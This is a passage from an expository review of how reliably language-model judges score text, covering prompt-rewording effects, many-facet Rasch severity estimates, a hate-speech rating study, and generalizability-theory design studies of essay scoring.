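The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The benchmark has 880 cases, each with two wordings of the same instruction. The judges also answered the same wording again, so that run noise could be subtracted:

effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeated runs

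For rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the average effect was −0.181, which means that rewording the prompt changed about 18 more ratings in every 100 than rerunning it did. For three tasks with two possible answers, the effects were between −0.034 and −0.057. Much of the difference came from the number of points on the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence scores into "high" and "low", the effect shrank to −0.074.

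Some newer judges, but not all, did much better than older ones. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062, compared with 0.298 for an older Gemini Flash model, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.180. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models.

The subtraction can mislead when a judge's repeated runs disagree, because there is less agreement to lose. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating on repeated runs only 67% of the time, so its small loss of 0.054 is poor evidence of stability. Claude Haiku 4.5's loss was 0.206 through a direct connection and only 0.124 inside an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent), but its self-agreement also fell from 0.998 to 0.684. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge on a task where its self-agreement is below 0.90.

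A harder test is to reverse the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept each rubric's descriptions but made 1 the best score and 5 the worst. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same scores once they are converted back. On SummEval, about 81% of Gemma-4-31B's scores and 82% of GPT-5.4's were unchanged after reversal. When rerun with the original numbering, Gemma repeated 98% of its scores and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Measured against those reruns, reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. The drop for GPT-4o-mini was 24.9 points.

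The loss exceeded a threshold of 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks. Even GPT-5.4 lost 0.155 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

### When a rewording is a new instrument

Choi and colleagues treat a full paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own consistency test. This keeps their experiment simple but leaves out much of the variation that matters in practice, because prompts written by two researchers for the same rubric will rarely differ by only a few typos.

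Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested full paraphrases in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Claude 3 Opus wrote four alternatives to each prompt, and human annotators rated how well the pairs matched in the task they asked for, with an average score of 76 out of 100. With a fixed prompt, five runs had a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.89. Across the paraphrases, kappa averaged 0.40 over tasks and judges. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80, but the paper rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may overstate their agreement.

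No one wording was clearly better. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best paraphrase's correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. But changing the wording could still change which system won. In a test of factual question answering, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third among four models, depending on the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found a similar problem on a small scale, where a second template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

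Subasic and colleagues argue that newer models have the same weakness, but their evidence is thin. They measured how well GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o, not with itself under different prompt wordings.

An equivalence score of 76 also allows real differences in meaning, and even one synonym can matter. In HelpSteer-2, Choi and colleagues changed the definition of complexity from "How sophisticated is the response?" to "How complex is the response?" A simple idea explained at unnecessary length might score higher on the second question. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a C_V of 1.08 on this criterion and no more than 0.17 on the other four. The synonym may be the reason, but this is a guess without results for each variant.

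Someone has to check that two prompts mean the same thing before comparing their scores, because the scores alone cannot show it. If the prompts rank the samples differently by more than run noise explains, either the meaning changed or the judge responded to an irrelevant detail, and the data may look the same in both cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues check automatically that both wordings ask for the same labels and that neither inverts the question, but they acknowledge that "factually correct" and "accurate" could still set different standards for a judge.

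Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use a stricter procedure in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which studies judges that decide whether an AI agent broke a written safety policy. Three annotators compared each pair of policies on six points: the force of the rule, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the implied threshold. Under this procedure, "is prohibited from" counts as equivalent to "must not", but "should avoid" does not because it weakens the rule. A change that made the judge more lenient and did nothing else would only move the thresholds, but a change in scope or exceptions could reorder the samples.

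Weng and colleagues also check that verdicts change when the policy does, because rewording would not affect a judge that ignored its instructions. Their four smaller judges changed 32% to 71% of verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. Equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1 percentage points more of these judges' verdicts than reruns did. For GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, rewrites changed no more verdicts than reruns did.

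Other judges do much worse when the meaning of the criteria changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for grading answers in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for answers from a Gemma model, and 32.2% for answers from a LLaMA model. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but this is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

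Neither C_V nor ρ includes such a test. A judge that ignored the rubric and scored every summary by its length would probably pass both.

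## Many-facet Rasch models, which estimate each judge's severity

Choi and colleagues fitted each judge separately, so each judge's thresholds included its overall severity. To find out which judge is stricter, and by how much, an analyst can instead fit all the judges together and estimate each one's severity on a shared scale. Linacre (1989) introduced the usual model for this in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*. It takes Rasch's formula, ability minus difficulty, and also subtracts the judge's severity. An analyst can add other facets, such as the prompt variant, in the same way.

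### How severity enters the score

For a scale from 1 to 5, the model is:

log[P(score = k) / P(score = k − 1)] = θ − δ − s − τ_k

- θ is the latent quality of the sample.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. It is higher for criteria on which high scores are harder to get.
- s is the severity of the rater.
- τ_k is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k.

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the sample's net position, θ − δ − s, is 0.5. The log-odds for the four steps are then 2, 1, 0 and −1. A 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a 1, and a 3 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 2. A 4 is as likely as a 3, and a 5 is about 0.37 times as likely as a 4. These ratios, with the requirement that the five probabilities sum to 1, give the first row of the table. The second row is for a judge one logit stricter.

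| Judge | Net position | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | .02 | .13 | .36 | .36 | .13 | 3.46 |
| Stricter | −0.5 | .13 | .36 | .36 | .13 | .02 | 2.54 |

The stricter judge lowers this sample's score by 0.91 points. The same extra severity would lower the score of an excellent sample, at a net position of 4, by only 0.13 points.

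The graded response model compares all scores of k or more with all lower scores. The Rasch version compares k only with k − 1, so a threshold is the position at which those two scores are equally likely. This makes little difference to the predictions. With the same thresholds and α = 1, the graded model would give means of 3.38 and 2.62. More importantly, the Rasch model has no α to estimate, because it assumes that every rater and criterion discriminates equally well.

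### Raters who score different samples

Severity estimates are most useful when each rater sees only some of the samples. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) analysed an exam for technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges marked 287 candidates on 15 tasks. Three judges marked each candidate, taking five tasks each. One candidate got 25 points out of 45 and another got 33, but after adjusting for their judges' severity, the model put them at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. That difference is negligible compared with the first estimate's standard error of 0.27, yet a raw pass mark of 30 would have failed the first candidate and passed the second. Such cases were rare, and the rank correlation between raw scores and adjusted estimates was 0.976.

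The adjustment was possible because the judges rotated among tasks and candidates, which linked them all directly or indirectly. Linacre and colleagues warn against giving each judge a separate task, because a low average could then mean a hard task or a strict judge, and there would be no way to tell which from the scores. The same would happen in a panel of language models if one model scored only accuracy and another only fluency.

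Logits are hard to explain to people who receive the scores, so analysts often convert them to a "fair average", the score a sample would be expected to get from a rater of average severity. In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes gives an example from a German writing exam. The 18 trained raters differed in severity by up to 4.64 logits. The two strictest raters scored one candidate, who averaged 4.33 (level 4 after rounding) but had a fair average of 4.84 (level 5). Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 candidates, about 17%.

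Those two strict raters agreed closely with each other, so their marks would have looked sound in a check of agreement alone. The model detected their severity only because other raters were more lenient. If the whole panel had been too strict, the fair averages would also have been too low, and correcting them would have required benchmark ratings from outside the panel.

### Why Rasch analysts keep the model and question the data

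Judges probably differ in discrimination (α), but many-facet Rasch models assume they don't, because otherwise severity would have no single meaning. Suppose two yes-or-no judges both have a threshold of 0, but one has α = 2 and the other has α = 0.5. They say yes to a good sample at θ = 1 with probabilities of .88 and .62, and to a poor sample at θ = −1 with probabilities of .12 and .38. The first judge is more lenient with good samples and stricter with poor ones. If both had the same α, the judge with the higher threshold would be stricter with every sample.

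Equal discrimination also means that a sample's total score contains all the information the model uses to estimate its quality. In a fully crossed study, the model therefore ranks samples in the same order as their plain averages do. What it adds in such a study is severity estimates and checks on how well the data fit the model.

According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of the manual for Linacre's program Facets, most statisticians look for a model that explains the data, while Rasch analysts treat the model as a definition of measurement. They regard data that depart from it as a distorted picture of the thing measured. These departures can still be important because they may reveal problems such as bored students or a wrong answer key, and the remedy is to fix the test and keep the model.

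This policy is reasonable for someone designing a rubric, who can rewrite a criterion that works poorly. It is less suitable for someone who has to use scores already collected, because a judge that scores almost at random counts as much toward θ as a reliable one.

### Infit, outfit and separation

The usual measures of misfit start from the gap between each score and the score the model expects:

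z = (score − expected score) / √(expected variance)

Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's scores. Infit weights each z² by the expected variance, so it equals the sum of the squared gaps divided by the sum of the variances. Both should be close to 1. Values above 1 mean the rater's scores are less predictable than the model expects, and values below 1 mean they are more predictable.

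Outfit is more sensitive than infit to rare, unexpected scores. In the example above, a sample at a net position of 4 has an expected score of 4.92 and a variance of 0.08. If a judge gives it a 3, z² is about 47. If the judge's other 99 scores fit perfectly and have an average variance of 0.8, this one score raises outfit to about 1.46 but infit only to about 1.05. A high outfit can therefore come from one parsing error, while a high infit usually means that the judge is erratic across many samples.

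Linacre's rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and other analysts prefer 0.7 to 1.3. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* points out that common cut-offs like these do not seem to be based on simulations, and that the range expected by chance depends on the number of people in the data.

A rater with low fit values may be bunching its scores in the middle of the scale, or giving every criterion the same score because of a general impression. The Council of Europe chapter adds that when exams use paired markers, low values can also mean that one marker copied the other. High values also need careful reading because the expected scores come from the panel. If nine judges miss a factual error and a tenth catches it, the tenth judge's low scores are unexpected, so its fit gets worse.

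Separation reliability is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that is not due to estimation error:

separation reliability = (observed variance − average error variance) / observed variance

For samples, separation reliability serves much the same purpose as the marginal reliability that Choi and colleagues report, so a value near 1 is good. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, which fits the model separately to human and language-model ratings of summaries, uses it this way. For raters, a value near 1 means that they really differ in severity. It was .98 for the German exam, despite the raters' extensive training. But a judge that scores thousands of samples has a very precise severity estimate, so even trivial differences can give a high value, and the spread in logits is more informative. If severities have an observed standard deviation of 0.05 logits and standard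 errors of 0.01, separation reliability is .96, although the judges are interchangeable for most purposes.

### Versions that relax the assumptions

The smallest extension gives each judge its own thresholds. When Linacre and colleagues tried this on their exam, the spread of severities doubled, but the candidates' order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of estimates. They kept the shared thresholds, partly because they would otherwise have to estimate a whole set of thresholds for each new judge.

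Generalized many-facet models give up equal discrimination. They multiply the difference between quality and difficulty by a slope that depends on the rater and the criterion, so sharper raters count for more. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add three further features:

- Each rater can have a bias toward a particular sample, which affects its scores on all criteria. The variance of these biases measures how inconsistent the rater is.
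- This bias can depend on the previous sample. A positive carry-over effect, for example, means that a rater is stricter after seeing a good sample.
- Discrimination can rise or fall over the session, as raters warm up or tire.

The paper tests the model on 100 people who each smelled ten odours and rated them on four scales, such as pleasantness. It compares versions of the model by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). The generalized model scored 11,166. Adding biases toward particular odours, a more flexible distribution of θ, and variation in how each odour fares on each scale lowered this to 9,660. Also modelling changes over the session lowered it only slightly further, to 9,646. Discrimination rose from 0.86 times its typical value at the first odour to about 1.10 times by the eighth or ninth, so people improved with practice. The evidence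 for carry-over was weaker, since even the raters with the largest carry-over estimates had credible intervals that included zero.

For language models, the first feature is probably the most relevant. A judge that scores each sample in a separate call has no memory of the last one, so carry-over and fatigue should appear only when one conversation contains several samples. A judge's severity can still change when the developer updates the model, and Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit tests for this with a many-facet Rasch model.

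### Thresholds in the wrong order

In the Rasch model, the thresholds don't have to increase. Suppose the two middle thresholds in the example swap, giving −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. A 3 is now more likely than a 2 only above 0.5, but a 4 is more likely than a 3 anywhere above −0.5, so 3 is never the most likely score. The graded response model can't produce this pattern because its thresholds must be in order. In that model, a rarely used score would appear as two thresholds very close together.

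Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, describe considerable controversy over what disordered thresholds imply about fit. On one view, "strongly agree" should require more of the measured trait than "agree", so disorder means that the scale is not working. Winsteps' *Andrich Thresholds* argues that disordered thresholds neither cause misfit nor interfere with the estimates, and that merging categories to remove them makes the estimates less precise. It considers them a problem only for someone who reads the thresholds as boundaries between categories. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* explains that disordered thresholds mean raters seldom use a category, not that the category is easier to reach.

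The second view is right about the mathematics, but disorder is still useful to know about. If 3 is not the judge's most likely score for any sample, a 3 may not mark a distinct middle level of quality.

### Nine language models and a hate-speech questionnaire

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies these tools to language models that rate social media comments. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments by answering ten questions about each. The questions included the comment's sentiment, respectfulness, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation, and calls for violence and genocide, and one asked directly whether it was hate speech. The corpus suits this study because its creators used a Rasch model to build a scale from the human ratings.

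Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Llama 3.3 70B, used the same questions to rate 5,990 comments and a reference set of 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Here θ is the hatefulness of a comment. A rater with low severity is "lenient" only in the statistical sense that it gives high scores, which means it flags comments readily.

The study fits the model in three ways.

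| Scale | Ratings used | Held fixed | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | People's | Nothing | Everything |
| LLM-only | The nine models' | Nothing | Everything |
| Human-anchored | The nine models' | Comment scores and question difficulties from the human scale | Model severities and thresholds |

The human-only and LLM-only scales order the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because the comments vary so widely, from supportive to murderous. But some comments had only four human raters, and the noise in their scores would lower the correlation.

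The scales differed more in what the questions measured. Sachdeva and Boudol aligned the two scales at the sentiment question and compared how far the other questions were from it. The milder questions had similar spacing on both scales, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were further from sentiment on the LLM-only scale, which suggests that the models agreed with those questions only for more extreme text. More consistent ratings can also stretch a logit scale, but that would have widened the gaps between the milder questions too.

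The thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. They had one step out of order for insult and for status (whether the comment calls a group inferior), and no clear order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well on most questions, including violence, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 on the reference comments. A comment usually either calls for violence or doesn't, so the models can agree closely despite disordered thresholds if they mostly choose the extreme answers. The problem may lie with the questions more than with language models, since the human scale also merges the five answers to each of the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions into two.

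On the human-anchored scale, all nine models had lower severity than the median human, meaning they flagged comments more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, at −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 was furthest away, at −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general capability index, so stronger models tended to flag less.

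Severity also depended on the prompt, so an estimate applies only to a model with a particular prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, putting genocide first, most models became stricter. The change was significant for the four least capable models, with odds ratios from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. The latter is a shift of 0.61 logits, slightly more than the original gap in severity between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4. Asking each question in a separate prompt moved most severities by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax's fell by 0.63.

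### Turning a suspected bias into a parameter

A single severity cannot represent a judge that is unfair only to some samples. Analysts can test for this by adding an interaction term, an extra amount of severity that applies when a given judge scores a given kind of sample. Educational researchers call this effect differential rater functioning.

For example, an analyst who suspects that a judge favours long answers can label each answer as long or short and estimate the judge's extra severity toward long ones. If this is −0.5 logits, the judge's odds of giving a long answer the higher of two neighbouring scores are e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the odds expected from its overall severity and the answer's quality. The estimate comes with a standard error, so the analyst can test whether the extra severity differs from zero.

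However, if the answer's quality, θ, is estimated from the same panel's ratings, it absorbs any preference for length that all the judges share, and the interaction terms show only how each judge differs from the others. Detecting a shared bias requires anchoring θ to values from outside the panel.

Analysts can also test every combination of rater and category without suspecting a particular one beforehand, but they must allow for chance findings. In the Council of Europe chapter's exam data, 3.9% of the 611 pairings of a rater and a candidate had an absolute t-value of at least 2, which is no more than chance would produce. Of the 54 pairings of a rater and a marking criterion, 18.5% reached that level. As far as a few marks per candidate can show, the raters were not harsher on particular candidates, but many were stricter on some criteria than on others.

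Sachdeva and Boudol add interaction terms to the human-anchored model. Of the 90 terms, one for each combination of model and question, 30 were significant. All nine models were more likely to apply the overall hate-speech label than their general severity predicted, and most were less likely to agree that a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people but only two of the nine models called it dehumanising. Another comment described violence against disabled people. People and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only one model called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally, and that safety training makes them call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group.

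A second set of terms covered the group a comment targets. Of the 126 combinations of nine models and 14 groups, 82 were significant. Chance would produce only about 13, even at a lenient 10% significance level. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily, while most of the more capable ones flagged them less readily.

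### What anchoring assumes

The anchored model assumes that the human scores are correct. In each round of fitting, the program updates the free estimates but leaves the anchored ones unchanged, according to the Winsteps manual. Any difference between human and LLM judges must then appear in the LLM judges' severities, thresholds and interaction terms, or as misfit.

This matters for the results on target groups. If the human raters overlooked some of the hostility in comments about Muslims, any model that rated those comments accurately would seem too quick to flag them. All nine terms point in the same direction, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a bias common to the nine models. The interaction terms are evidence that the models treat certain groups differently from how these annotators did, but they don't show who was right.

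Anchoring also treats the human scores as exact. This is a fair approximation for the reference comments, which have more than 200 ratings each. It is weaker for the larger set that supplied the target-group results, where some comments have as few as four raters. Ignoring the error in those scores makes the interaction terms look more precise than they are.

Finally, anchoring assumes that a question means the same thing to people and models. The question-level terms suggest this is not quite true. If "dehumanising" has a narrower meaning for the models, a single severity for each model averages over questions it endorses too readily and others it endorses too reluctantly.

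### Severity depends on the task

A correction for a judge's severity on one task may not work on another, because severity can change, even in direction. It varied from one question to the next even within the hate-speech study. Its practical meaning also depends on what is being rated. A judge that readily gives high scores is harsh on a comment's author when it rates hatefulness, but generous to an essay's author when it rates quality.

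In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025) compared the severity of GPT-4, three people and an older machine-learning system. Teachers watched videos of science lessons and wrote about what they noticed, and each rater marked whether the answers showed the required understanding. GPT-4 was the most lenient and the older system was the strictest, with the people in between. The variance in severity among the five raters was 0.25 on answers about the students' ideas and 6.34 on answers about how the teacher in the video responded, a more interpretive task. A severity correction from the first task would have been far too small for the second, even though the raters and the teachers were the same.

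## Splitting score variance among samples, judges, prompts and runs

A many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each judge is. Someone planning an evaluation also needs to know how much a score would change with another judge, prompt wording or run, and which of these would help most if added. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates both by dividing the variance of the scores among its sources. It treats the judges, prompts and runs in a study as draws from a larger set that the researcher would have accepted equally well.

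A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source. A design study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, such as five judges with one run each.

### Variance components

Judges A and B from the earlier example illustrate the first stage. A gives five summaries 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and B scores each summary one point lower. The summaries' mean scores (1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5) have a variance of 1.3, and the judges' mean scores (3.4 and 2.4) have a variance of 0.5. Because the gap between the judges is the same for every summary, the variance components are 1.3 for samples, 0.5 for judges and 0 for everything else.

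Real judges also disagree about particular samples, and some of that disagreement remains in each summary's mean. The analyst uses the leftover variance to estimate this remaining disagreement, then subtracts it. With repeated runs, the analyst can also split the leftover variance into judge-by-sample disagreement and run noise.

The second stage depends on how people will use the scores. Relative error includes only what can change the order of the samples. Absolute error also includes what moves all the scores up or down together. Kishore gives the formulas for a crossed design with n_j judges, n_q prompt variants and n_r runs of each combination:

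relative error = (sample × judge)/n_j + (sample × prompt)/n_q + (sample × judge × prompt)/(n_j n_q) + run noise/(n_j n_q n_r)

absolute error = relative error + judge/n_j + prompt/n_q + (judge × prompt)/(n_j n_q)

Each name stands for a variance component. Reliability is then:

reliability = sample variance / (sample variance + error)

With relative error, this ratio is the generalizability coefficient, Eρ², which suits rankings and correlations. With absolute error, it is the dependability coefficient, Φ, which suits pass marks. For a single judge in the example, Eρ² is 1.3/1.3 = 1 and Φ is 1.3/1.8 = .72.

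Extra runs shrink only the run-noise term. The other terms stay the same however often one judge rescores a sample with one prompt.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli's essay audit provides variance components for real judges. The hypotheses and main analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000, and 1,400 were English school essays from four sets in the public ASAP corpus. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider cut off access partway through. The study took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

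On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, the 219-point gap mentioned earlier. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at .50 and .53. The other ten judges also scored below the reference on average. The reference is a single score per essay from essay-correction websites, so it may be too high or too low overall, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on it.

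The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the highest and lowest of the 11 judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. The gap will naturally be larger among 11 judges than between two people, but comparing standard deviations avoids this problem, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

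A judge's severity varied with the essay set and the scoring format. Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, was harsher than the human raters on all four English sets. When judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, some became harsher and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

Sunkavalli also rewrote the rubric in each language and compared the order of the judges from most lenient to most severe. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was .89 in Portuguese and .56 in English. Eleven judges form 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs changed order in Portuguese and about 12 in English. Only the Portuguese result passed the study's threshold of .80.

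A judge's severity may vary with essay quality, even under one prompt wording. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that were marked too generously. To avoid this artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two essay sets, but they did not on a third and showed the reverse pattern on the fourth.

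### A worked design study

For the Portuguese essays, the variance components were:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × essay question | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Sunkavalli uses "prompt" to mean the essay question that the students answered. All the scores in the table come from one judging prompt, so the components don't measure the effect of its wording.

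The first two rows add up to 14,552, the variance among samples. For one judge and one run, absolute error is the sum of the other four components, 9,641, so absolute reliability is 14,552/(14,552 + 9,641), about .60. With ten runs, the run component falls to 188 but the other three stay the same, and reliability rises only to .65. With three judges and one run each, all four components fall to a third, and reliability is .82.

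| Design | Calls per essay | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 1 | .72 | .60 |
| 1 judge, 10 runs | 10 | .79 | .65 |
| 3 judges, 1 run each | 3 | .89 | .82 |
| 3 judges, 3 runs each | 9 | .91 | .84 |
| 6 judges, 1 run each | 6 | .94 | .90 |

Even unlimited runs of one judge would leave absolute reliability at .65. Sunkavalli also calculated a coefficient that counts only run noise as error, and it reached .80 with a single run for nine judges and with two runs for the other three. Like Kishore's figures for repeated runs, this coefficient measures only how well a judge reproduces its own scores. Much of the run noise was avoidable, since running the models at a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of it, depending on the judge.

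The calculation assumes that each added judge is an independent draw from the same population. Six of the 12 judges were versions of Claude, and three closely related models would probably reduce the error by less than the table predicts. Any mistake that all the judges make counts as variance among samples, which raises the calculated reliability. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found that the choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the error when 16 language models rated school lessons, and that the models shared much of the rest.

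"Absolute" reliability measures how close a score is to the average of all the judges that the researcher might have used, not to a human standard. Sunkavalli's 12 judges averaged about 88 points below the human reference. Adding more judges like them would bring a score closer to their average but would not correct that difference.

### Severity changes between model versions

The judge in an evaluation can change without anyone choosing to change it, because companies replace their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Portuguese essays. In all five pairs, the models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

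| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well in both. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected "silent" shifts, in which severity changes but agreement does not. The study accessed every model through one hosting service, so changes in how the service ran the models could have caused some of the shifts.

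*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found larger changes when language models reviewed conference submissions. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers. The drop persisted under three changes to the prompt and the software that called the model.

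Newer models are not always stricter. Two of Sunkavalli's five were more lenient, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also rejects the idea of a general trend. It describes a replacement that changed much more than severity. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of research proposals, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A constant correction could not fix this, because scores that hardly vary contain little information about which proposals are better. A design study based on the old version would also be useless for the new one, because the variance components have changed.

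### Two expectations that failed

Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for judges' severity changes which judge looks best. The test ranks the judges, rather than the systems they score, by their agreement with human scores. It measures agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size.

Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order, but the largest reversal was .029, and shuffled corrections could produce reversals of up to .107 by chance. The 16 swaps are therefore no evidence that severity does harm when choosing a judge. The test can't rule out harm, however, because it could detect only reversals larger than about .11.

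The other expectation concerned halo, the tendency to let one overall impression affect every sub-score. Halo is the usual explanation when a judge's residuals from a many-facet Rasch model rise and fall together across criteria. The average correlation among these residuals was .264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and .148 for human raters on two of the English sets. The difference of .116 just exceeded the .10 threshold set in the planned analysis.

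But that comparison used different essays and different criteria for people and models. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the result reversed:

| English essay set | Median judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. However, Sunkavalli had not originally planned this check, and the measure is unstable. The same human raters had values between .00 and .26 when the model was fitted without the language models. Sunkavalli therefore regards the comparison between judges and human raters as an open question. The evidence is clearer that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces halo. When six cheaper judges did this, their median halo fell from .31 to .16.

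### How many prompts, judges and runs

Sunkavalli's variance components come from a single prompt wording, so a researcher can't use them to decide how many prompt variants to use. Kishore's tutorial varies the wording, with 120 written requests, three judges, four prompt variants and five runs. Its data are simulated, so the results demonstrate the method but aren't evidence about real models.

| Prompt variants | Judges | Runs | Calls per sample | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
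|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Four calls spread over two prompt variants and two judges give higher reliability than five runs of one prompt-judge combination. Going from 12 calls to 60 raises reliability by only .01.

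These figures treat the three judges as examples of a wider class. A researcher interested only in this panel's scores can treat the judges as fixed. The panel's average disagreement with other possible judges about a sample then counts as part of that sample's score, and relative reliability for the 12-call design rises from .93 to .98. Both values are correct, but .98 applies only to these three judges.

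Kishore also built a preference for long answers into the simulated judges. The 12-call average still correlated at .88 with the human scores and passed the usual tests of agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the variance components for real judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences among the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error in the average safety score over all answers, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The overall effect of prompt wording was below 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from prompts that made some judges stricter and others more lenient, which largely cancels out in the overall effect.

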